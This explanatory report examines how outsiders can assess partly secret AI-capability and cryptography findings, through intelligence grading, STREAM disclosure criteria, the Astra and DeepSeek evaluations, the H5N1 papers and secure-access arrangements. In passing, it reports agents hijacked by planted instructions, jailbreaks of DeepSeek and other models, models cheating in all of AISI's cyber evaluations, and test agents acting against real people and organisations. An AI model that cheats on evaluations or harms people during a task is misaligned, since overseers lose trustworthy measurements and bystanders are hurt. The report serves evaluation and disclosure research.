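Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies' choice to study their most promising drugs may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to make a reader ask who paid. The direction of bias in government findings can be unclear. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, and notes that only people with classified access can say.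 If it did, readers would have a reason to doubt that the agency warns the public promptly, though its present warning could still be true.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson cannot verify today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can. An expert whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right evidently knows something. Some secret findings also become checkable when officials declassify documents or developers release models, as has happened with a number of older technical claims. The Kimi K3 assessment offers a quicker check. If outsiders could match its ExploitBench score, they would have some reason to trust the testers on the private part too, though not a conclusive one, because testers may take more care over results that they expect others to check.

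### How intelligence services grade reports

Intelligence services often have to use reports they can't check, and have developed ways of grading them. NATO and the US Army have used a two-part grade. A letter rates the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and a number rates the information, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge. A report graded B4 contains doubtful information from a usually reliable source.

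Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, explains that the letter reflects how often the source's past reports proved true, and the number reflects how probable the reported fact is given all other available information. In the worked example, the number loosely corresponds to the prior, and the letter helps set the likelihood ratio. A grader who also improves the number because the source has a good reputation counts that reputation twice.

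Graders often seem to match the grade for a report's accuracy to the grade for its source's reliability. Samet describes an Army field exercise in which 87% of grades were matched pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is legitimate, because reliable sources tend to report true things. But when Samet tested 37 Army captains, about three-quarters treated the two scales as closely linked. The captains also differed widely in the probabilities they assigned to the same grade, although each was fairly consistent. Samet suggested replacing the pair with a single number for the chance that the report is true.

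An outsider would find it hard to grade a first result from the NSA's new benchmark. The agency has a long record, but the benchmark has no public one, so F (reliability cannot be judged) is a defensible grade for the benchmark as a source of measurements. The number, which rates the credibility of the result itself, should depend on other evidence about the model, and the result should count as "confirmed by other sources" only if somebody else has checked it.

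American intelligence agencies also follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which assigns percentage ranges to words for probability. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. On this scale, the positive test in the worked example makes the danger "likely" if the agency reports faithfully (69%), a "roughly even chance" if the agency might have made the claim anyway (49%), and "unlikely" if the finding is only that at least one of five tests was positive (38%).

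The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst could consider a danger likely but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one test. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The two are not fully independent, though, since flimsy evidence doesn't justify a likelihood of 97%.

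The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and consider other explanations. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its analytic products must follow these rules, though it is unclear whether a benchmark result counts as an analytic product. CAISI and AISI are not American intelligence agencies, so the directive doesn't bind them.

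### When a weak finding is enough to act on

People often have to act before they know whether a finding is right. A simple rule is to act when

probability of the danger × loss that the action would avoid > cost of acting

The rule uses avoidable loss because the size of a disaster does not justify a step that would do nothing to prevent it.

Suppose closer monitoring of users would avoid $40 million of harm if the model in the worked example is dangerous. Monitoring costs $12 million, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 12/40, or 30%. Withdrawing the model would avoid another $60 million of harm but cost another $36 million, so it is worthwhile when that probability exceeds 60%.

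| What the reader knows | Belief | Monitor? | Withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | No | No |
| At least one positive among five tests | 38% | Yes | No |
| One positive; 15% chance of a claim regardless | 49% | Yes | No |
| One positive; 3% chance of a claim regardless | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| One positive, faithfully reported | 69% | Yes | Yes |

A weak finding can therefore justify a minor step but not a major one. An independent check might be valuable because, in the table, it raises belief from 49% to 64%, which changes the decision about withdrawal.

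Reversible steps have a further advantage, because the developer can stop monitoring if a later test comes out negative. This advantage is greatest when more evidence is expected. If the finding is classified, that evidence may never arrive, and a temporary measure can then last indefinitely without anyone showing that it is still needed.

The responses to the cryptography warning fit this rule fairly well. The NSA's guidance told operators to record which algorithms their systems use. That is relatively cheap, and they would need the list for the planned migration even if the discovery turned out to be unimportant. But Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

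Organisations that share a belief can also sensibly act on it at different speeds. The NSA wants the most sensitive networks to move at once. It noted in its press release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so secrets that will still matter in ten years are worth protecting now. Britain's cyber agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. It could do so without doubting the discovery, since for many organisations moving earlier may prevent less harm and rushing may do more.

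### The objection that the numbers are invented

The 20% prior and the 15% chance of a claim regardless of the result were not measured, and a critic could say that the arithmetic makes guesses look like knowledge. Ioannidis's work on medical research drew a similar complaint. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but argued that his proof was partly circular because his model severely limited how much evidence any study could provide. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) records criticism of his pessimistic assumptions and notes that his framework treats every hypothesis as either true or false. The worked example has the same weakness, because dangerous capabilities come in degrees. A model that can attack a small, undefended network may fail against a large company.

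The critic is right that nobody should quote the 49% as a measurement, but the arithmetic helps show which assumptions matter. Two readers who begin at 10% and 40% instead of 20% would reach 50% and 86% after a faithfully reported positive result. If there is a 15% chance that the agency would claim a positive result whatever the test showed, they reach only 30% and 72%. At those levels, monitoring is barely worthwhile for the first reader and clearly worthwhile for the second, and only the second would withdraw the model. This disagreement comes from their priors, which they could miss if they argued only about the quality of the test.

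Avoiding numbers would not remove the guesswork. Samet's captains assigned widely different probabilities to the same verbal grades, and each might have assumed that the others understood the words the same way. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model also acts as if the probability were above or below some threshold, even if nobody writes it down. A range usually reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the reader can act without settling the exact probability. If the range includes the threshold, the next step is to investigate the uncertain input that could move the range furthest.

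## Publishing part of a finding

Partial disclosure means publishing some of a finding's method and results while withholding what is hazardous or secret. It can still give outsiders enough information to find many of the finding's errors. For example, AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and the Astra models included how many attempts the models made, how many tokens they could use and how long a human might take, none of which would help anyone attack a network.

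### What testers can usually release

The details in this table are usually safe to publish.

| Detail | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and successes | Work out how much of the result chance could explain |
| Elicitation budget (tokens, tools, time) | Judge whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or a lack of effort |
| Baselines | See whether the score is high for a person or for an older model |
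| Scoring rules | Tell one success in 16 attempts from 16 successes in 16 |
| Thresholds set before the test | Check that nobody moved the line after seeing the score |
| A sample task, partly blacked out | Judge how hard and how relevant the test is |
| Known flaws | Discount the result, as readers could once AISI disclosed its router error |

Some details of a finding are riskier to publish than others. Stating a budget of 100 million tokens is harmless, and releasing a single sample task does little harm, since a model that memorises it gains only one answer. But the exact prompts that got a model past its safeguards would also work for an attacker, and a published threshold could help a developer avoid a designation by showing it how low to keep its model's score.

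Testers usually have to withhold working attacks on unpatched software, laboratory steps for making a pathogen more dangerous, the full contents of private tests, and tasks that would expose an intelligence operation. Sometimes even the conclusion reveals too much. If an agency says a model found a flaw in a particular program, attackers learn where to look.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for what to publish about chemical and biological tests in model reports, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

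| Group | What the report has to state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; where the grading criteria came from and who checked them. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
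| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards that were on; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Performance (3) | Summary figures such as the average; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baselines (5) | For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored, and how the testers got their best work from them. Otherwise: why there is none, and what comparison replaces it |
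| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what result would have refuted it; predictions for the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For example, to meet the minimum on the meaning of scores, a developer must say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the developer must also give score ranges, explain the reason for them, and say whether the testers chose them before the test.

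McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't troubleshoot like an expert. A higher score is only minor evidence that it can, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. If an agency published a rule like this with its result, readers would know that a high score was a reason for more testing, not proof that the model was dangerous.

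The standard also shows how to redact a sample question. Its example hides the pathogen, the trait to be enhanced and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the question requires a complete protocol, that the hidden steps of a good answer take about 600 words, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

When a detail is too sensitive even for this, the developer can withhold it without losing credit if it states in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and that party supplies an attestation about it. This works less well for government findings because, if AISI ran the test, it can't also be the independent party. Somebody else with access would have to vouch for the withheld details.

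A good STREAM score shows only that the reporting is thorough. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see what is wrong with it. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, so trials that measure how much a model helps human novices would need further criteria.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by at least one company, but no company came close to meeting that many on any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part on one of its tests, while Google DeepMind never met more than five. No company published an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete result that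 would have changed its conclusion. A company can usually publish all of these at low hazard, so secrecy is a poor excuse for omitting them. All three assessors had helped to write STREAM and had to make some subjective judgements, though they invited the companies to object before completing the assessment.

### What outsiders can test: Irregular and Astra

A few totals can be enough for a useful reanalysis. The security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, which Irregular reported to the affected parties. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems that people use.

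Irregular did not publish which challenges each model solved, but the totals are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for Astra's higher score. The evidence for Astra is weakest if the two models solved no challenges in common. They would then have differed on 120 challenges, of which Astra solved 86. If the models were equally good and the challenges independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about twice in a million.

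The results by difficulty are more informative. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones, while neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular did not predict difficulty very accurately.

The percentages also limit how many Elite challenges there can be. If they are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 solutions imply that the other three groups contained about 200 or more challenges, which leaves at most about 27 Elite challenges. A model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would still fail all 27 about 6% of the time. If these are the "fully hardened targets" that Irregular says Astra could not successfully attack, the evidence that it can't is fairly weak.

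Irregular left out the number of attempts per challenge, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards. If Astra had more attempts or better tools than Sol, part of the gap comes from those advantages, and outsiders can't tell how much. This is less worrying because AISI, using different tasks, also found that Astra succeeded where Sol had always failed. Both tests relied on OpenAI for access, so they are not fully independent, but their tasks are unlikely to share the same fault.

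### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A finding is easier to check when anyone can download the model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, summarises tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

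In its security tests, CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

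An outsider with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek models, apply a known jailbreak and see whether the rate is close to 94%. The 8% rate for the American models is harder to check because only one of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss, can be downloaded. The others run on their developers' servers, where the developers can change the model or its filters at any time.

An earlier outside test supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak on the original DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it worked on all 50. It worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. The Llama result is a reason to doubt that the developer's nationality explains DeepSeek's weak safeguards.

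This matters because officials presented the results as a contest between countries. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", but tests of three models from one company cannot establish that. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected in an October 2025 essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that CAISI had offered no evidence of a backdoor or spyware. His objection is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it doesn't affect the jailbreak figures.

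Some of the summary figures need more context. "12 times as likely" could mean 60% versus 5%, or 1.2% versus 0.1%. The claim that DeepSeek costs more rests on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI does not explain in the summary why it chose that model. The evaluation still had practical value. Budd's (2026) letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing cites it as research that helps businesses avoid unsafe models.

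CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a finding can depend on its unpublished part. Two of the nine benchmarks that NIST lists used unpublished material. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 81% to 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 78% to 44% on CAISI's private PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek's model learned from public test material, or because it is unusually weak at the skill PortBench measures. Outsiders could investigate by writing new tasks of the same type, which would be much easier if CAISI published a few sample tasks from PortBench.

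### How accurate details can mislead

A tester can mislead readers without publishing anything false. OpenAI's report on o3 listed a score of 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1's. As Reed and colleagues explain, OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it allowed. OpenAI disclosed the format, but not how it might affect the comparison.

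A missing baseline can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

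Safety rules can also unintentionally bias what readers see. Suppose a model succeeds at some attacks and fails at others, and the testers withhold the logs of every success because those logs contain working exploits. The public logs will then show only failures and make the model look harmless. Sample tasks can mislead in the same way if only the easy ones are safe to print, so STREAM requires the developer to say whether its example is representative.

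The best protection is a list of all the tests, including the withheld ones. Irregular took its headline from the suite with the largest improvement, but it also reported that Astra was hardly better than Sol at evasion (52% against 51%). An agency could publish a similar list with some results blacked out, so that readers would at least know how many were missing.

### Two cryptography announcements in one week

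Sometimes publishing the result would reveal the dangerous part. Two cryptography announcements from late 2026 show how this affects what outsiders can check.

On 30 November, Anthropic published its results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is used in several post-quantum standards. The main result was a new attack that would run on quantum computers. Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and on the day of publication they issued *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a paper from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

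Because they had the attack itself, they could work out how much computation it would need. Its running time grows much more slowly than expected as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. But the current standards fix n at 256 and gain security by adding more components. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, to break the smallest version of the standards. A day later, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice cryptography.

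Lean, a proof-checking program, also verified that each step of Anthropic's proofs follows from the last, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic or its AI model on the logic. They do have to check that the theorem means what the announcement claims. As the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warned about earlier work, such proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, which often takes a human expert to check.

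Lean cannot check how hard Anthropic looked for other attacks. The company said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, which is reassuring only if it made a serious attempt. CIRG therefore urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they put into each. These details are low-hazard, and the same kind of information makes a failed AI evaluation meaningful.

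The following week's announcements gave outsiders much less information. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. After consulting the government on what to disclose and when, the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact timing of the discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but Martin reports that its chief technology officer would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

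Many people confused the two sets of results at first, because the NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic published the lattice papers and did not say whether the two were connected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be exposed within days or weeks. Johnson also notes that neither the companies nor the American government had said whether the secret discovery breaks any algorithm or only weakens the assumptions behind it.

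*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from specialists, who gave different advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thought that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, but that RSA might be fine for now. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if quantum computers had also made great progress. Prince had better information, but he may have kept his advice broad to avoid revealing which algorithm was weak.

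Naming the algorithm would have helped its users decide what to replace first, but attackers could also have used the name to choose what to study. Anthropic did not face this choice in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use.

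### Proving an ability without revealing the method

If an attack takes little enough computation to run, its discoverer can prove that it works without explaining how. For example, suppose the attack forges digital signatures, which use a secret key to show who sent a message. An outsider creates a new pair of keys, keeps the secret one, and gives the discoverer the public one and a random message to sign. If the discoverer returns a signature, anyone can use the public key to check that it is valid. The outsider sets the challenge because the discoverer could have prepared an answer to one it chose itself.

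With HAWK, Anthropic could go further and let people run the attack, which took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A challenge of the kind described above would keep the code secret but reveal which scheme is weak. It would also show only that the attack works at the key size tested, and observers would have to trust that nobody leaked the secret key. Several outsiders could each set a challenge to reduce that risk.

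The same approach works for hacking. An outsider can hide a random string on a new machine and ask the testers to have their model retrieve it. Retrieving the string would show only that someone got in. To learn more, observers would need evidence that no human helped and a count of the challenges the model failed.

The companies cannot give such a demonstration if the secret discovery of December makes a cipher easier to break but the attack still requires too much computation to carry out. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence against the discovery. They could still publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record that would let readers confirm later what the companies knew in December.

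Google tried another way round this problem in March 2026, when it claimed to have a far more efficient quantum attack on a form of elliptic curve cryptography. No existing quantum computer could run it. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to convince others that someone has an answer without revealing it. A team led by Keegan Ryan, who later assessed the lattice results, found that the proof system would accept false claims, and Google had to correct it. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

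### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, American officials faced a similar question about two papers on bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

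The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed both. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it would work on a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. The board's advice wasn't binding, and the editor of *Science* said his response would depend heavily on a clear plan for sharing the details.

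No workable plan appeared for sharing the details only with the people who needed them. These people included laboratories that track flu in many countries, since a list of dangerous mutations would tell them what to look for. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check them and stop the information from spreading further. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly under the various national and international laws, and that redaction was not viable for these papers. In the United States, the obstacles included export controls and freedom-of-information law. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

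In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. One reason was that no one had found a channel for sharing the details. The revised papers were also clearer about the risk, and Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance, and concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce this outcome. Both papers came out in full by the end of June.

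Redaction would have left scientists with only the general conclusions, unable to judge whether the experiments supported them. Much of the early alarm had already come from accounts of Fouchier's work that left unclear how deadly the airborne virus was. Redaction would also have protected less than it seemed to, because other laboratories already knew from the announcement that such a virus was possible.

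Details of software flaws are easier to handle than details of flu mutations because the person who most needs them is usually the software's owner. Irregular could report what Astra found to the affected parties without setting up a new system. A biological evaluation has no equally obvious recipient. The virologists best able to assess the danger of a model's answers work in many institutions and countries, so an agency that wants them to check its finding must first decide which of them may see the details.

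## Letting outside researchers work with the secret material

An agency that cannot publish the details of a finding may still be able to let a few vetted outsiders work with the restricted material under secure access, with rules limiting what they can take out of the room. Statistical agencies have long used this arrangement for confidential records about people and businesses. In the late 1990s, a team with similar access checked two air pollution studies central to a national political dispute. Governments have barely begun to try secure access for AI evaluations.

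### How a census data centre works

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run secure research centres where outside researchers can analyse records that the bureau is not allowed to publish. The agency that owns the data must first approve the project. According to a presentation by Georgetown University's centre (Georgetown FSRDC, 2019), a Census proposal must show, among other things, scientific merit, a real need for non-public data and the benefit to the bureau that the law requires.

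The researchers then go through vetting. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes a background investigation, fingerprinting and an oath of confidentiality. Researchers who pass become unpaid Census Bureau employees and face the same legal penalties as staff for disclosing confidential data.

Outside researchers who use the Census Bureau's confidential data work in a room with a camera and may not bring in electronic devices. The Census Bureau (2024) forbids them to discuss confidential information outside its secure facilities, even with approved members of their own team. Nothing may leave before a disclosure review, which covers programs, notes and written summaries as well as statistics. The bureau's Disclosure Review Board sets the guidance for these reviews, according to the bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023).

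These reviewers look for information that could identify a person or a business. They don't have to decide whether the researcher's conclusion is correct, or whether it embarrasses the bureau. They can do part of the review by applying fixed rules, such as hiding any figure that describes very few people. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether a sentence about how a model got past a firewall would help an attacker. A reviewer of AI findings would therefore have to rely more on judgement, which makes it easier to remove criticism in the name of security.

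At the National Center for Health Statistics, which has its own data centre, *Disclosure Review Policies and Procedures* also requires output to match the research questions in the approved proposal. This helps prevent researchers from searching for personal information, but it would be a poor rule for checking an AI evaluation. Someone admitted to check the scoring might notice that the testers had used the wrong version of the model, and would then need new permission to report it.

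### The air pollution reanalysis

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later Arden Pope and colleagues used data on 552,138 adults from an American Cancer Society study. Among the 50 cities with fine-particle measurements, death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

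The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these results in 1997 to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and refused to publish their health records. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that the study was attacked as "secret science". Critics also objected that smoking or lack of exercise might explain some of the deaths, and that the pollution measurements covered too few years.

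In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include the Society's study. HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, so neither the regulator nor the industry controlled its budget.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how HEI chose the team. HEI's board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the work. The board excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but did not automatically exclude people who had expressed opinions about the new limits. The panel invited applications, and 13 teams from the United States, Canada and Europe responded. It looked for experience with other people's data and an independent, critical approach. It also checked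 for conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original scientists or authorship of part of the EPA's review of the evidence. The panel chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 all the parties signed a memorandum on access. Krewski's team had to keep the original data in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or dispose of all copies at the end. The original scientists supplied their data, explained technical details and had the right to comment on the results, but did not take part in the reanalysis. HEI had already committed to describing every method, analysis and result publicly, and in April it presented the analysis plan for public comment.

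The work began with an audit of a sample of the original data. The auditors found a few errors in how the original researchers had coded subjects or decided whom to include, but none made a material difference. They could not audit the air quality data behind the cancer society study, so Krewski's team built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results. When the team repeated the original calculations, the difference in death rates was 28% rather than 26% for Six Cities, and 18% rather than 17% for the cancer society study.

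The team then tested whether the findings depended on choices the original scientists had made. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status to the analysis changed little. Other changes weakened the findings:

- In the Six Cities data, the link between fine particles and deaths fell substantially when the team took account of the decline in pollution over time, though it remained statistically significant.
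- In the cancer society data, the link shrank when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

HEI published all this in July 2000, along with comments from the original scientists and from a separate review panel. The panel thought the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have gone too far. Readers could therefore see what the experts disagreed about, and roughly how much it mattered, without seeing anyone's health records.

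The reanalysis made it very unlikely that the original results came from faulty arithmetic or one convenient choice of method. It could not show that fine particles caused the deaths, because it used the same participants, and HEI's reviewers stressed that no single study of this kind can establish causation. More data later supported the finding. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reports on one extended analysis of the cancer society study. Krewski co-wrote an earlier follow-up with Pope, Burnett and colleagues, so it was less independent of the original team than his reanalysis.

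The process took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to publication in July 2000, and the EPA set its limits without waiting for the results. HEI timed the work to inform the agency's next review. A similar delay would be a bigger problem for AI, where developers replace models within months. But a reanalysis that found a fault in a test method would still be useful for every later model that an agency tested in the same way.

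### The rule against unavailable data

The reanalysis did not end the dispute over secret science. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule on the subject and published the final version on 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended. The final rule required the agency to give less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP).

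Three environmental groups sued. Later that month Judge Brian Morris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana ruled that the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as an internal procedure so that it could take effect immediately. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reports that he also expressed "significant doubt" that the agency had issued it properly. The EPA, by then under President Biden, asked him to throw out the rule, as the court's *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021) records, and he did so on 1 February. The case was about the agency's legal powers, so it did not settle how much weight such studies deserve.

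The rule has a reasonable basis, because errors are more likely to survive when nobody outside a research team can examine its data, and readers should then be less confident in the result. But a better rule would be based on who has checked the data and what they were able to check. A rule based only on whether data are public would treat an unexamined study the same as Six Cities, whose data outsiders had spent two years testing. It would also favour research on subjects that need no confidentiality, whatever its quality.

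### The model, the test and the logs

Krewski's team mainly needed the original data, but an AI evaluation has at least three kinds of material, each of which can reveal different errors.

| Material | Errors an outsider could find | Errors that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Weak elicitation; refusals mistaken for inability; a score that doesn't recur on a similar test | Faulty tasks or scoring in the secret test |
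| The test set | Vague tasks; answers available online; wrong marking rules; defences weaker than described | Miscounted or omitted runs |
| The logs | Miscounted successes; cheating; interrupted runs; use of the wrong model version | Abilities that better elicitation would have brought out; runs missing from the logs |

Logs are probably the best place to start, because researchers can read them without running a dangerous model again. They can also find problems that nobody thought to look for. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone who saw only the final scores could not have known which successes to question. AISI has released software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record, and outside reviewers could use it too.

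*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access also gives them some of the model's internal data and lets them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets them examine all of the model's internals.

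These differences matter most when a model appears safe. A model may score low in a black-box test because the evaluator didn't find the right prompt, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. Grey-box access can also show the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which lets evaluators estimate how often it would give a particular answer without asking as many times. This probably helps less with a 32-step attack, which the model still has to carry out.

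Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, and extra documents help little because nobody can read them all. Outsiders checking a published finding also need the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

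Charnock and colleagues focus on outsiders who test a company's model. Checking a government's finding is harder because the developer controls the model, the agency controls the test and the logs, and either can prevent a reproduction.

Safety is another reason to do this work at the agency's own facility. In the incident where agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, as was standard in its tests. An outsider who repeated such a test with weaker containment could cause another incident. AISI has since tightened security around its evaluations, and said in October that more work remained.

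### What anyone has actually run

In 2024 AISI and Anthropic tried a form of secure access with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data the user cannot see. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and test data, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The code then ran in a secure enclave, hardware designed to keep data hidden even from the computer's owner, and only the results came out.

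The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's tests, so it protected no real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Most of that time went on agreeing what to run, while moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. A real evaluation would probably need much longer negotiations, since both sides would have real secrets at risk.

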